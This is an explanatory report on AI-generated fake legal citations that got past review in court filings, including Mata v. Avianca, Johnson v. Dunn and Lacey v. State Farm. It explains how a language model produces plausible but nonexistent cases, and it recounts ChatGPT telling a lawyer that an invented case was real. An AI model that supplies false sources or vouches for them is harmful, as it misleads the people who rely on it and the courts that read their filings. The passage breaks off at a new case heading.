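# AI-fabricated citations that passed review by large law firms and expert witnesses

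## Citations in court filings and how they are supposed to be checked

A fabricated citation is a reference, produced by an AI tool, to a court case or article that does not exist. Since 2023, courts in the United States and elsewhere have received many filings containing them, usually because someone asked a chatbot to support an argument and copied its answer. Some of the filers represented themselves and had neither legal training nor access to a legal database. Others were experienced lawyers at large firms, or academics giving evidence on their own subject. Their errors are harder to explain because they had the knowledge and tools to discover that a source did not exist, and colleagues often read the documents before any judge did. Why these reviewers missed the errors depends on what each was checking for.

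### What a citation is for

In the United States, as in England and other common-law countries, earlier court decisions are a source of law. Lawyers support their arguments by citing favorable decisions on similar facts, and each citation shows the court and the opposing side where to find the decision. The citation "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)" gives the parties, the volume (516), the series of bound reports (U.S., for the Supreme Court), the page on which the decision begins (217), and the year. Decisions outside the bound series often carry a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases.

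Expert witnesses also cite published research so that the judge and the other side's expert can check whether it supports their claims. Without citations, a judge who is not a psychologist could not easily evaluate a psychologist's claim.

### From first draft to signature

Large firms divide the work on a filing by seniority. Sworn declarations in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describe how one routine motion was prepared. A lawyer below partner rank wrote the first draft and sent it to two supervising partners, one of whom returned revisions. The drafter added the revisions, checked the text for grammar and typing errors, got that partner's approval, and then signed and filed the motion electronically with his own login. The signature block named four lawyers.

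Before a document is filed, someone is supposed to verify every citation in it, a step called the cite-check. Firms commonly give the job to a junior lawyer or a paralegal. If a supervisor adds a citation after the cite-check, it reaches the court unchecked. A judge cannot tell from the finished document whether anyone did the check.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule prescribes no particular check, and courts have had to decide what a reasonable inquiry is for each person who handled a document. Richmond (2025) writes in *The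 Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

An expert declaration is written testimony by a specialist whom one side's lawyers retain to answer a question. Either the expert writes a draft or the lawyers write one after the expert explains their views, and they then exchange revisions. Lawyers may suggest wording and order, and staff at the firm may format the footnotes. The opinions must be the expert's own, and the expert signs under penalty of perjury, which exposes them to prosecution for a knowingly false statement. It is easier to lose track of who is responsible for the footnotes, because the lawyers have some reason to assume that a scholar knows the literature, and the scholar has some reason to assume that a law firm checks references.

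### Mata v. Avianca

The first famous case involved a small law firm and no expert witness. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability, had run out. Mata's lawyers, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, needed legal authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

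Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the response. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Neither was a novice. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), in *Memorandum of Law*, the brief in which lawyers for Schwartz and the firm argued against punishment, put the start of Schwartz's practice in 1992 and LoDuca's law degree in 1985. Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, swore that no court had sanctioned either man "in over thirty years of practice". (A sanction is a penalty for misconduct, such as a fine.)

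In June 2023, federal judge P. Kevin Castel described in *Mata v. Avianca* what each lawyer had checked. LoDuca read the filing for style, testifying that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not read any of the decisions it cited. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and there was no evidence that he asked him how he had found the cases.

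Schwartz did check some of the citations. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and a billing error had cut off most federal cases on its cheaper database, Fastcase, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He used Fastcase to confirm two of the cases it gave him. He also looked for the full text of the most useful one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, though his testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. He assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it was.

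Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases. Judge Castel searched too, found nothing for several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and LoDuca attached the results to a sworn affidavit. Castel later called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* "opinion" gibberish, and thought anyone who read even its opening passages would have recognized it as fake. He found that both men had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after these warnings, and fined them and the firm $5,000 jointly.

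Fabricated citations can easily be copied into later filings. When Schwartz's defence lawyers filed their brief about the fake cases, its table of authorities listed three of them alongside the genuine ones. The lawyers caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

*Mata* is weaker evidence about the value of seniority than its fame suggests. Schwartz had spent his career on workers' compensation and personal injury claims in New York, but in this case he was researching a federal bankruptcy question under a treaty, at a firm with poor research tools. A specialist with Westlaw might have done better, but *Mata* doesn't show whether that is true.

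### How a model writes a citation to nothing

ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. It looks nothing up unless someone connects it to a search tool. It can produce convincing legal citations because they follow a rigid format. In a passage about airline claims, for example, a surname and "v." are likely to be followed by an airline's name, a volume number, "F.3d" (the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints federal appeal decisions), a page number, a court and a year. Each part fits the ones around it, but the prediction process never checks whether the citation refers to a real decision.

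The fake *Varghese* opinion named as its author a judge who sits on the court in question, but its docket number belonged to another case. It cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, as 516 F.3d 1237, and *In re BDC 56*, which is at 330 F.3d 111, as 330 B.R. 466. In both citations the name and volume number are right and the rest is wrong, which looks very much like a partly reproduced citation with the gaps filled by probable text.

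Models invent scholarly references in a similar way, attaching real authors' names to titles that nobody published. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search for references in four scientific fields and looked them up in three bibliographic databases. Between 11.4% and 56.8% had no match, depending on the model. The true rates of invention are probably somewhat lower, because a second check of 75 supposedly invented references found that eight were real. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the models gave any. This is consistent with the record in *Mata*, where ChatGPT cited no cases in its first answer and began inventing them after Schwartz typed "provide case law".

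*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) has the best recent figures on false citations of court cases. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name and number belonged to different cases. About a quarter were false in the early GPT-3.5 versions. The share fell to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, the latest version tested. The count excludes real cases cited for points they do not support, so the full error rate is higher.

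At error rates like these, a human checker can easily miss a false citation. If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations from GPT-5.1 would have roughly a three-in-four chance of containing at least one false one. But a lawyer who looked up three of the twenty would find all three sound about four times in five, and might well stop there.

Search tools make fabricated citations less common but don't eliminate them, because the model still writes the reference itself after reading the search results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and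 some may have been real. The researchers suspect that systems which read many pages before writing blend the addresses they have seen into new ones. A system can also find the right source and get its details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), search-equipped models got every field of a reference right in only 50.9% of entries. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

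### Existence, identity and support

"Checking a citation" can mean any of several tasks, and a document can pass one while failing another.

An existence check means looking up the citation in a database to see whether the source exists. One of the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*, "Greer v. Warden, FCC Coleman I", fails this check because there is no such decision. Other checks are impossible when the source doesn't exist, but they can appear to succeed if the checker relies on the chatbot's own text. Schwartz was in this position with *Varghese*. ChatGPT's excerpt matched his citation and supported his argument, and only a search outside ChatGPT could have shown that the case was fake.

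A checker can interpret a failed search correctly only by knowing what the database should contain. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 genuine citations that returned no result on CourtListener, a large free archive of court opinions. When they used AI models as citation checkers, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged about two thirds. Schwartz made the opposite mistake, assuming that a case he could not find was real but hard to find.

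An identity check compares each element of the citation with the source, including the names, title, court, date and number. The motion in *Johnson v. Dunn* also cited "Wilson v. Jackson, 2006 WL 8438651". That number belongs to a real document on Westlaw, *Douglas v. Ingram Barge Co.*, a maritime injury case from West Virginia, so a checker who only confirms that the number leads somewhere will miss the error. Wrong page numbers in the bound reports are even harder to detect this way, because the volumes are paginated continuously and almost any plausible page falls within a case. Reading the *Douglas* opinion would also have exposed the *Wilson* citation. But if a footnote links to an article that supports the point and gives the wrong title or authors, only an identity check catches the error. A reference that leads to a real source under the wrong title, author or case name is a garbled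 citation.

A support check means reading the source to see whether it says what the document claims. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, for a rule about how precisely a plaintiff must identify the defamatory words. The case is real but contains no such rule.

The most common citation errors may be references to real sources that do not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, of 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions from 15 models, 1.6% pointed to provisions that did not exist and 45.2% pointed to real ones that did not support the claim. Checking only whether the provisions existed would have caught about one error in thirty. Another AI model classified the citations, and a three-person legal team agreed with its verdicts on wrong or invented citations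 in 91% of the answers they compared. The proportion will not carry over directly to American case law, but it suggests that a lawyer who confirms only that everything cited in a brief exists may miss most of the errors.

### Which cases are known

The cases since *Mata* that best explain why review failed are those in which a large firm or a recognised academic vouched for the document, and sworn declarations or a court order record who did what. Without such a record, nobody can tell which step let the citation through. These records are biased, since most of the accounts come from people facing punishment. In *Mata*, for example, Schwartz first swore that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, then conceded at the hearing that it had been his research, not a supplement to it.

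All of these cases are known because someone checked the citations. The opposing lawyers did so in *Mata*, where they represented Avianca, and in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where they represented a prisoner. A false citation would leave no record if no opponent or judge looked it up, or if a cite-checker removed it before filing, so the known cases can't be used to calculate how often review fails.

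## Butler Snow in Johnson v. Dunn: a partner's additions that no one checked

*Mata* left open whether lawyers with good research tools and long experience in a subject would have caught the false cases. *Johnson v. Dunn* comes close to testing that. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a suit by Frankie Johnson, an Alabama prisoner. Its lawyers had Westlaw, the partner in charge had represented the Alabama Department of Corrections for more than twenty years, and the legal points at issue were routine for anyone who does this work. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT.

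Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama punished three of the lawyers on July 23, 2025, in a 51-page order that reproduces much of their sworn declarations and their statements at a hearing. Although they were facing punishment, their accounts agree on the main steps, and several things they said did not help their case.

William Cranford drafted, signed and filed both motions. He was "of counsel", meaning neither a partner nor an associate, and had worked on prisoners' individual suits for more than two years. Matthew Reeves, a partner, supervised those suits day to day and was assistant leader of the firm's constitutional and civil rights litigation group. William Lunsford, also a partner, led the group.

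### What the five citations led to

Both motions concerned discovery, the stage before trial when each side demands documents, written answers and testimony from the other. The first asked for permission to depose Johnson, or question him under oath, because the federal rules require a judge's approval when the witness is in prison. Johnson's lawyers agreed that he should testify but wanted the prison system's documents first. The second motion asked Manasco to make Johnson answer written questions and hand over documents. Four of the false citations were in the first motion and one was in the second.

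| Citation | What the motion cited it for | What a lookup returned |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Baker*, 539 F. App'x 937 (11th Cir. 2013) | Broad rights to discovery | A real *Baker* from the same court and year, at 529 F. App'x 987, about a criminal sentence. The cited page belongs to *Williams v. Morahan*, which does not discuss discovery |
| *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, 2021 WL 1118031 (N.D. Ala. 2021) | Refusal to delay a deposition over unrelated discovery disputes | Only a 1939 Alabama appeal about a traffic offense |
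| *Greer v. Warden, FCC Coleman I*, 2020 WL 3060362 (M.D. Fla. 2020) | Refusal of a prisoner's request to delay his deposition | Nothing |
| *Wilson v. Jackson*, 2006 WL 8438651 (N.D. Ala. 2006) | Leave to depose a prisoner, with no good cause for delay | No such case. The number belongs to a maritime injury case |
| *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.*, 2006 WL 3343787 (M.D. Fla. 2006) | General objections to discovery requests carry no weight | A real case with that name, court and docket number, but no such ruling |

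Of the five citations, only *Greer* matches nothing real. The other four contain something real, which a hurried checker could take for confirmation. A search for *Baker* finds a real 2013 decision from the cited appeals court, and its volume and page numbers each differ from the cited ones by a single digit, so the mismatch looks like a typo. A search for *Williams v. Asplundh* by name or docket number would also find a match. But anyone who read what these searches returned would have seen that none of it supported the motion.

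The case descriptions also fit suspiciously well. Three of the four cases in the first motion supposedly involved a court refusing to postpone a deposition, two of them in a prisoner's case, which was the dispute in front of Manasco. *Kelley* and *Wilson* were supposed to be decisions of her own court. A lawyer who had found a ruling from the same court on the same facts would probably have wanted to quote from it. When asked for cases supporting a proposition, ChatGPT had restated the proposition and attached case names to it.

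The four false citations in the first motion were all in one paragraph, not scattered through a long brief, where spot checks often miss them. Looking up any of them would have revealed a problem, and Manasco wrote that "even the most cursory" investigation would have done so quickly. Johnson's lawyers looked them up and told the court on May 15, eight days after the first motion and three after the second, that the citations appeared to be fabricated, "possibly through the use of generative artificial intelligence". Manasco ran her own searches, found none of the cases, and the next day issued a show-cause order, which requires lawyers to explain why the court should not punish them.

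### The first motion

Cranford wrote the motion for leave to depose Johnson and sent it to Reeves and Lunsford, copying Daniel Chism, an associate. Reeves revised the second paragraph. He wanted authority for the point that a deposition can go ahead while other discovery disputes are unresolved, so, according to his declaration, he "performed a search" on ChatGPT. He added the results to the draft as a string citation, a list of cases offered for a single point. He did not look up any of them in Westlaw or PACER, the federal courts' online records system.

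Reeves returned the revisions on May 7 without checking the cases he had added. Cranford worked the revisions into the final draft, read them for grammar and typing errors, and got Reeves's approval. Cranford signed and filed the motion the same day. Lunsford had other work and never read it. Chism had received the emails but did not review the motion either. All four lawyers' names were in the signature block.

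Cranford did not know that the citations came from ChatGPT, but he could see that they were new because Reeves had sent the edits in redline, which marks every insertion and deletion. At the hearing, he said that he normally corrected the language of a supervisor's revisions and checked their facts, because he usually knew the details and history of a case better than the partners did. He said he did "not typically check citations" from Reeves or Lunsford.

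Cranford did a real review, and it was sensible as far as it went. He checked what he knew better than his supervisors and left the law to them. He would have had a fair chance of catching a partner's mistake about a date or a prison transfer, but almost no chance of catching one about case law.

### The second motion

Cranford sent the draft of the motion to compel to Reeves at 11:43 a.m. on Saturday, May 10. Reeves replied at about 2:45 a.m. on Sunday. His revisions added authorities on page thirteen against "general" objections, the boilerplate lawyers use to resist discovery requests without giving specific reasons. He had again found a case through ChatGPT without verifying it. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, worked them in, and sent the new draft to both partners at 7:29 p.m. for final approval. Lunsford answered within about fifteen minutes that he had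 no changes, and Reeves sent none. Cranford filed the motion at 4:21 p.m. on Monday, May 12.

In the declaration that Manasco quotes, Lunsford misdates the 7:29 p.m. email to Sunday, May 18, six days after the motion was filed. Cranford swore that he circulated the revised draft on May 11, and the filing date supports his account. May 18 was also a Sunday, and the lawyers submitted their declarations the next day, so someone probably wrote down the wrong weekend. The court's order repeats the error, but it doesn't affect the sequence of events.

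Lunsford said he "briefly scanned" the document in those fifteen minutes, mostly the facts behind the motion and the bold headings of the legal arguments. He did not examine the authorities, because Reeves had already reviewed the draft and Cranford had always reliably incorporated a supervisor's feedback. He said he would have read more closely if he had been the only reviewer.

If that is true, the second partner's review was less thorough because someone had already reviewed the motion. Manasco was skeptical, concluding from his testimony that it would have been "extremely unusual" for Lunsford to verify a motion's contents. Either way, his approval did not add a check on the citations, and Cranford, who received it on Sunday evening, had no way to tell how much he had read.

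This time Reeves had sent his edits in plain text, with no marking to distinguish them from what Cranford had written. The record doesn't support blaming the format. Cranford knew where the additions were because he proofread them, and he had missed the four false citations in the first motion even though they were in redline. The format could have mattered more to Lunsford, who received a draft that already included the revisions. The lawyers' declarations, as quoted in the order, don't show whether the revisions were marked in that draft.

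Lack of time is not a convincing explanation either. Reeves was evidently working at a bad hour, but none of the lawyers is on record blaming tiredness or a deadline. Cranford filed the motion more than twenty hours after Lunsford's reply, and the lawyers spent part of Monday getting the court's permission to exceed the page limit. Looking up the added case would have taken a few minutes.

The signature block on the second motion named another lawyer who had not seen it, Lynette Potter, whom Cranford had included by mistake. She had not drafted, read or approved either motion, and had never formally appeared in the case. She was also one of several Butler Snow lawyers who had published articles about the dangers of AI in legal work. Benjamin Watson, the firm's general counsel, told Manasco that the firm had "no specific policy" on whose names belonged in a signature block and left the choice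 to the individual lawyer.

### Whoever adds an authority vouches for it

The false citations passed because of a working rule that Lunsford described in his declaration. He wrote that the group's "historical process" had created "an expectation and mutual understanding" that a lawyer who adds an authority makes sure it is accurate. He would not have expected Cranford to recheck authorities added by a senior, supervising lawyer.

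This rule makes sense because the person who finds a case is best placed to read it, and a firm would waste a lot of money if everyone who touched a draft looked up everything in it. But the rule provides for only one check, which the responsible lawyer may skip. It is weakest for a supervisor's additions, which tend to arrive after the drafter has finished researching and then go to a junior lawyer who by custom doesn't examine them. In the Butler Snow motions, a senior lawyer added the last text, and it got less scrutiny than anything else in the draft.

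Cranford and Lunsford both described the arrangement as routine, and nobody said Cranford was afraid to question a partner. Even a firm that encouraged its junior lawyers to speak up would have filed these motions if those lawyers never opened the cases.

At the hearing, Manasco asked Lunsford why he expected Cranford to sign without reviewing the new citations. Lunsford answered that his group's cases share much of the same law, and that he or Reeves would often notice where a draft needed authority and paste some in from material they already had. He said this had become the group's "cadence" over almost fifteen years, and that most of what the two added came from earlier briefs in which they knew the authority existed.

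The missing second check did little harm when Reeves's additions came from old briefs. Someone had presumably looked up those cases, and they had already gone before an opponent and a judge. They might be out of date or a poor fit for the new facts, but they were very unlikely to be fabricated. When Reeves pasted in cases from ChatGPT instead, they looked the same on the page, and Cranford handled them exactly as he had always handled citations from old briefs.

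In his declaration, Lunsford called it "atypical" and "rare" for a supervising lawyer to add citations, but at the hearing he spoke of "a lot of occasions" on which he and Reeves did so. He may have meant that adding new research was rare and adding old material was common, which would make the two statements consistent, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

He also swore that in over a decade of working with Reeves, this was the only time he had encountered a citation that Reeves had failed to validate. Manasco called this "a big statement" and noted that he had described no investigation or procedure to support it. By his own account he assumed that other people verified citations, so he could not know how often they had failed to. The claim may still be roughly right, since an outside audit of these lawyers' other federal filings in Alabama found no fabricated citations. If so, the rule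 had worked as long as the citations came from real briefs, and the group had no reason to change it.

Manasco rejected custom as an excuse, writing, "This cannot be how litigators, particularly seasoned ones, practice in federal court." Cranford had not offered that excuse, and told her that by signing the motions he was vouching for their contents and that he had no excuse for failing to verify the citations.

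### The firm's rules on AI

In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* decision, Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers to warn them that a language model's output can look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wholly wrong. The email required lawyers who wanted to use the technology for legal research to get written permission from their practice group leader, use it only as a secondary tool, and check every result by traditional methods. In January 2025 the firm gave its lawyers access to CoCounsel, an AI research product from Westlaw, along with a second policy that required "the responsible attorney" to review and verify all output before relying on it or filing it.

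Lunsford said that when a court-reporting company offered his group free AI summaries of depositions, the lawyers reacted with "equal parts amazement and concern" and immediately agreed that they could never draft from the summaries. A firm committee was working on a fuller policy. In a 2026 ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), Judge Manasco criticized another firm that paid for AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it but had no apparent internal controls.

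Reeves admitted that he knew of the restriction and ignored it. He needed permission from Lunsford, who told the court that no one had ever asked him for it. The policy was almost two years old by then. Either nobody in the group had wanted to use ChatGPT for legal research in all that time, or people were using it without asking. Because the policy relied on people coming forward, the lack of requests doesn't show which.

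Reeves told the court that he began using the program in about March 2024 for personal questions about diet, family trips and colleges for his youngest son. He then used it at work, for background on a witness and for a survey of publicly available prison policies. A chatbot can be useful for these tasks even if it gets some details wrong, but when it is used to find case law, a citation with the wrong details is worthless. Reeves said that the two motions were the only times he had used AI and failed to verify the citations. He called it "a serious error in judgment", but in the statements Manasco quotes, he does not explain why he did not look them up.

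Manasco wrote that Reeves had "blown through all of his firm's internal controls". This overstates the controls, which were warnings, a permission requirement and an instruction to verify. All of them depended on the person using the tool, and none would have stopped a motion from being filed. Cranford could not enforce a rule about ChatGPT when he didn't know that anyone had used it, and no step before filing required him to ask.

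Butler Snow later promised to adopt a protocol under which someone reviews all the legal authority in every court document and confirms "the existence, accuracy, and relevance of each citation". These criteria correspond closely to the existence, identity and support checks. The protocol applies wherever a citation came from, so it would have caught all five citations even if no one suspected AI. Watson also said the firm needed "to make clear" that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them. Apparently this had not been clear before, at least in Lunsford's group.

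### Correct law, false cases

Manasco allowed Butler Snow to refile both motions with real authorities. The firm then argued that its legal propositions had been right, and gave this as one reason she should impose at most a modest penalty, on the firm itself.

The argument has some merit, because a court that relies on an invented case for a false rule may decide a dispute wrongly, and there was less danger of that here. Manasco rejected it anyway. She called the existence of genuine support "a stroke of pure luck" that did nothing to repair the waste and harm, since Johnson's lawyers still had to expose the citations and the court had to investigate. She also wrote that leniency on this ground would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers "already confident in their legal conclusion".

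"Luck" seems the wrong word for part of this, because a partner who has spent years on prison litigation is likely to be right that boilerplate objections fail. He knows the rule from experience and needs only a case to cite for it. That is why Manasco's second reason is better than her first. Reeves knew what a supporting case ought to hold, and the cases ChatGPT gave him matched. A beginner who was unsure of the rule might have had to open one of the cases to confirm it.

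Reeves's declaration is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. He wrote that he was looking for case law to support two propositions, and he had settled on both before he started.

### The sanctions and what followed

Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford and removed them from the case. She gave them ten days to send her order to every lawyer at Butler Snow, and to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the presiding judge in every pending case in which they appeared. If they complied, the order reached well beyond Alabama. Maryland had hired Reeves and Lunsford in 2023 to defend state officials in a class action over conditions at a Baltimore jail, according to The Daily Record's *Lawyers hired by MD in Baltimore jail lawsuit reprimanded for AI-generated citations* (2025).

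She also directed that the order appear in the *Federal Supplement*, the printed series of federal trial court decisions, and referred the three to the Alabama State Bar and any other authority that licensed them. She imposed no fine, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many similar cases to cite. She released Chism, Potter and the firm without sanctions, and did not penalize Dunn, who had known nothing about the fabricated citations. The lawsuit stopped for thirty days so his new lawyers could prepare.

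Lunsford had made his position worse after the citations came to light. Three hours after the show-cause order, he and Chism asked to be excused from the hearing, saying that neither had helped draft or file the first motion. At the hearing, Lunsford conceded that he had done nothing to find out how far the problem went before filing the request, which he said he had filed "quickly in haste on a Friday afternoon". Watson told Manasco that it should not have been filed.

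A representative of the Alabama attorney general told Manasco that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice". iNFOnews' *Judge sanctions lawyers defending Alabama's prison system for using fake ChatGPT cases* cites state spending records showing that Alabama had paid him and his firm more than $40 million since 2020. 1819 News reported that lawmakers held up a $200,000 prison contract for him because of the sanctions. But by August 2026 he was still at Butler Snow and still defending the prison system, which wanted to pay him another $38 million, according to States Newsroom's *Alabama Department of Corrections could pay private attorney additional $38 million* (2026). A legislator delayed most of that money for up to 45 days, but his complaint was about the cost of fighting lawsuits that the state might settle.

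The *Johnson* case was a very small part of this work. Burkhalter's *Other states settle cases, Alabama writes big checks* puts the fees of Lunsford's team in the case at $172,396, out of the $48.8 million Lunsford had received for defending the prison system by August 5, 2026. Burkhalter works for Alabama Appleseed, an advocacy group that opposes the contracts. He also reports that on the same day a lawyer in Lunsford's office filed a motion in another prison case, and that the group could read through its redactions. If so, a different pre-filing check failed a year after the firm promised to tighten its citation procedures.

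Neither States Newsroom nor Burkhalter mentions an appeal of Manasco's order or any discipline by the state bar. Both were writing about contracts, so they could easily have left out a pending bar complaint.

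## Filings passed between lawyers or firms

The lawyers behind the Butler Snow motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* belonged to one group and had long-established habits. In other cases the false citations passed from one firm to another, from a client to his lawyer, or from a drafter to colleagues whose names also appeared on the filing. In a larger team, more people can check a source, but each can also rely on someone else to do it.

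### Lacey v. State Farm: an outline sent to another firm

Jacquelyn Lacey sued State Farm, alleging that it had denied or delayed coverage in bad faith. By 2025 they were disputing internal documents that State Farm had withheld as confidential legal communications. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who decides part of a case on the court's behalf. On April 7 he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should inspect some of the documents privately. The docket of the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) contains his later sanctions order and sworn declarations from three of Lacey's lawyers.

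Two firms represented her, Ellis George and the much larger K&L Gates. Trent Copeland, an Ellis George partner and by his own description the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for a trial due to start on April 14, the day of the deadline. He left the drafting to others and put together notes and a bullet-point outline, using Google Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, along with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool. On April 9 he emailed the outline to Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, and Keian Vahedy, an associate there. He didn't tell them where the citations came from.

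Copeland swore that he could not tell whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had miscopied something. Miscopying could explain a wrong page number, but it is unlikely to explain an entire invented case and quotation. Ellis George later told Wilner that Copeland had used AI tools designed for legal professionals, but Gemini is not such a tool.

Vahedy wrote the draft. He confirmed that each case he found on Westlaw was valid and supported his point. He didn't do this for the cases in Copeland's outline because he had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards, and took the outline's sources to be "already cite checked". His approach was close to Butler Snow's rule that whoever adds an authority vouches for it.

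Keech read the draft on a Saturday morning and commented on the scope of the request and the choice of factual examples. He did not check the citations, and wrote that his long experience working with Copeland gave him no reason to doubt them. On April 13 Copeland approved the revised draft and said he and his firm would finalize and file it. Keech "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a cite-check. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief had already done one. Nobody at either firm had looked up the cases from the outline when the brief reached Wilner at about noon on April 14.

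K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from AI tools unless they had completed training on the specific tool, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access to any. The block did not affect research emailed by a trusted colleague at another firm. Wilner accepted that the K&L Gates lawyers did not know Copeland had used AI, and added that they had not asked him.

### What Wilner noticed and what he missed

The ten-page brief had 27 legal citations, of which Wilner judged about nine wrong in some way. The lawyers eventually listed ten that needed correcting, including slips that may have had nothing to do with AI. Two of the ten cases, *Booth v. Allstate* and *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, appear not to exist. Six are real cases, but the brief's quotations from them were invented or inaccurate, or should not have been in quotation marks. The other two had the wrong page number. Checking whether each cited source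 exists would therefore have caught only two of the ten errors.

The brief impressed Wilner, so he checked it on Westlaw. It quoted a California appeal decision, *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, as holding that an insurer's internal memoranda are not privileged unless someone wrote them for a lawyer, or at a lawyer's direction, to obtain legal advice. This was almost exactly what Lacey needed. The case is real, but the quotation is not in it. The brief also quoted *Booth* as saying that an insurer can't use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner searched for *Booth* by citation and by name and found nothing.

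In his order he wrote that the authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him and that he had come close to including them in a ruling. He discovered the problem within about four hours of receiving the brief, well before he had decided anything. Both sides filed on the same day and neither could reply, so State Farm's lawyers had no scheduled opportunity to point out the errors, and he was the only safeguard left.

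He also caught only two of the ten. He had looked up several of the cited decisions, but not all, and he missed *Davis*. A reader who looks up only the decisions that seem most helpful will tend to catch the boldest inventions, but may well miss a false authority for a point that already sounds right.

### The corrected brief

At 4:06 p.m. Wilner emailed the lawyers that he could not find the *National Steel* quotation or the *Booth* case as stated, and asked them to check both. At about the same time, Ellis George sent a second version of the brief, which still contained both false authorities. An assistant described the changes as cosmetic, but a string of stray letters had appeared in the middle of the *National Steel* quotation. Copeland later attributed the letters to a typing error and a technical fault during uploading.

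A third version followed at about 6 p.m. Copeland had sent replacements for the two citations, and Vahedy confirmed them and wrote to Wilner that the originals had been "inadvertently included". Both replacements were faulty. The new summary of *National Steel* used words from the opinion but kept the wrong page number. In place of *Booth*, the brief now cited an Arizona Supreme Court ruling for a sentence about how California courts behave. Wilner wrote that about half a dozen AI errors remained elsewhere in the brief.

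His order attributes this resubmission to K&L Gates. Keech swore that Copeland filed it, and the signature on the revised brief is Copeland's. Vahedy sent the covering email, which probably explains the difference.

The lawyers corrected only the two citations that Wilner had named. Keech admitted that by this point it was "obvious" that any cite-check had gone wrong, but he was confident that the problem went no further. He thought it had most likely come from the formatting and submission difficulties Ellis George had been having that day. Such difficulties can lead to a misplaced screenshot or an old draft being sent, but they can't produce a case with a volume number, a page and a quotation. To find out how *Booth* got into the brief, the lawyers would have had to go back to the outline.

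Only Copeland knew both that the outline came partly from AI and that two of its citations had failed verification. His declaration says he should have told his colleagues about the AI when he sent the outline, but it does not explain why he still said nothing after Wilner's email.

On April 15 Wilner issued a show-cause order and required Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each did so, and within three days they had the list of ten. The check that nobody had made before filing therefore took a few days at most. Copeland wrote that he had compared findings with his colleagues, and the three lists are so similar that they can't be counted as independent checks. All three place the *National Steel* passage on page 477, although Wilner had already located it on page 483 (it may appear on both).

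Wilner found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith", and thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. He struck Lacey's briefs on the issue and refused the documents and inspections she had asked for, although she had done nothing wrong. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's. K&L Gates had argued that it deserved no penalty because it neither signed nor filed the brief, but Wilner held both firms liable. He declined to punish any individual lawyer.

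The lawyers also argued that the brief had stated the law correctly. Wilner had himself noted that the invented material was not far off, but he called the argument "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

### Wadsworth v. Walmart: two signers who never saw the motions

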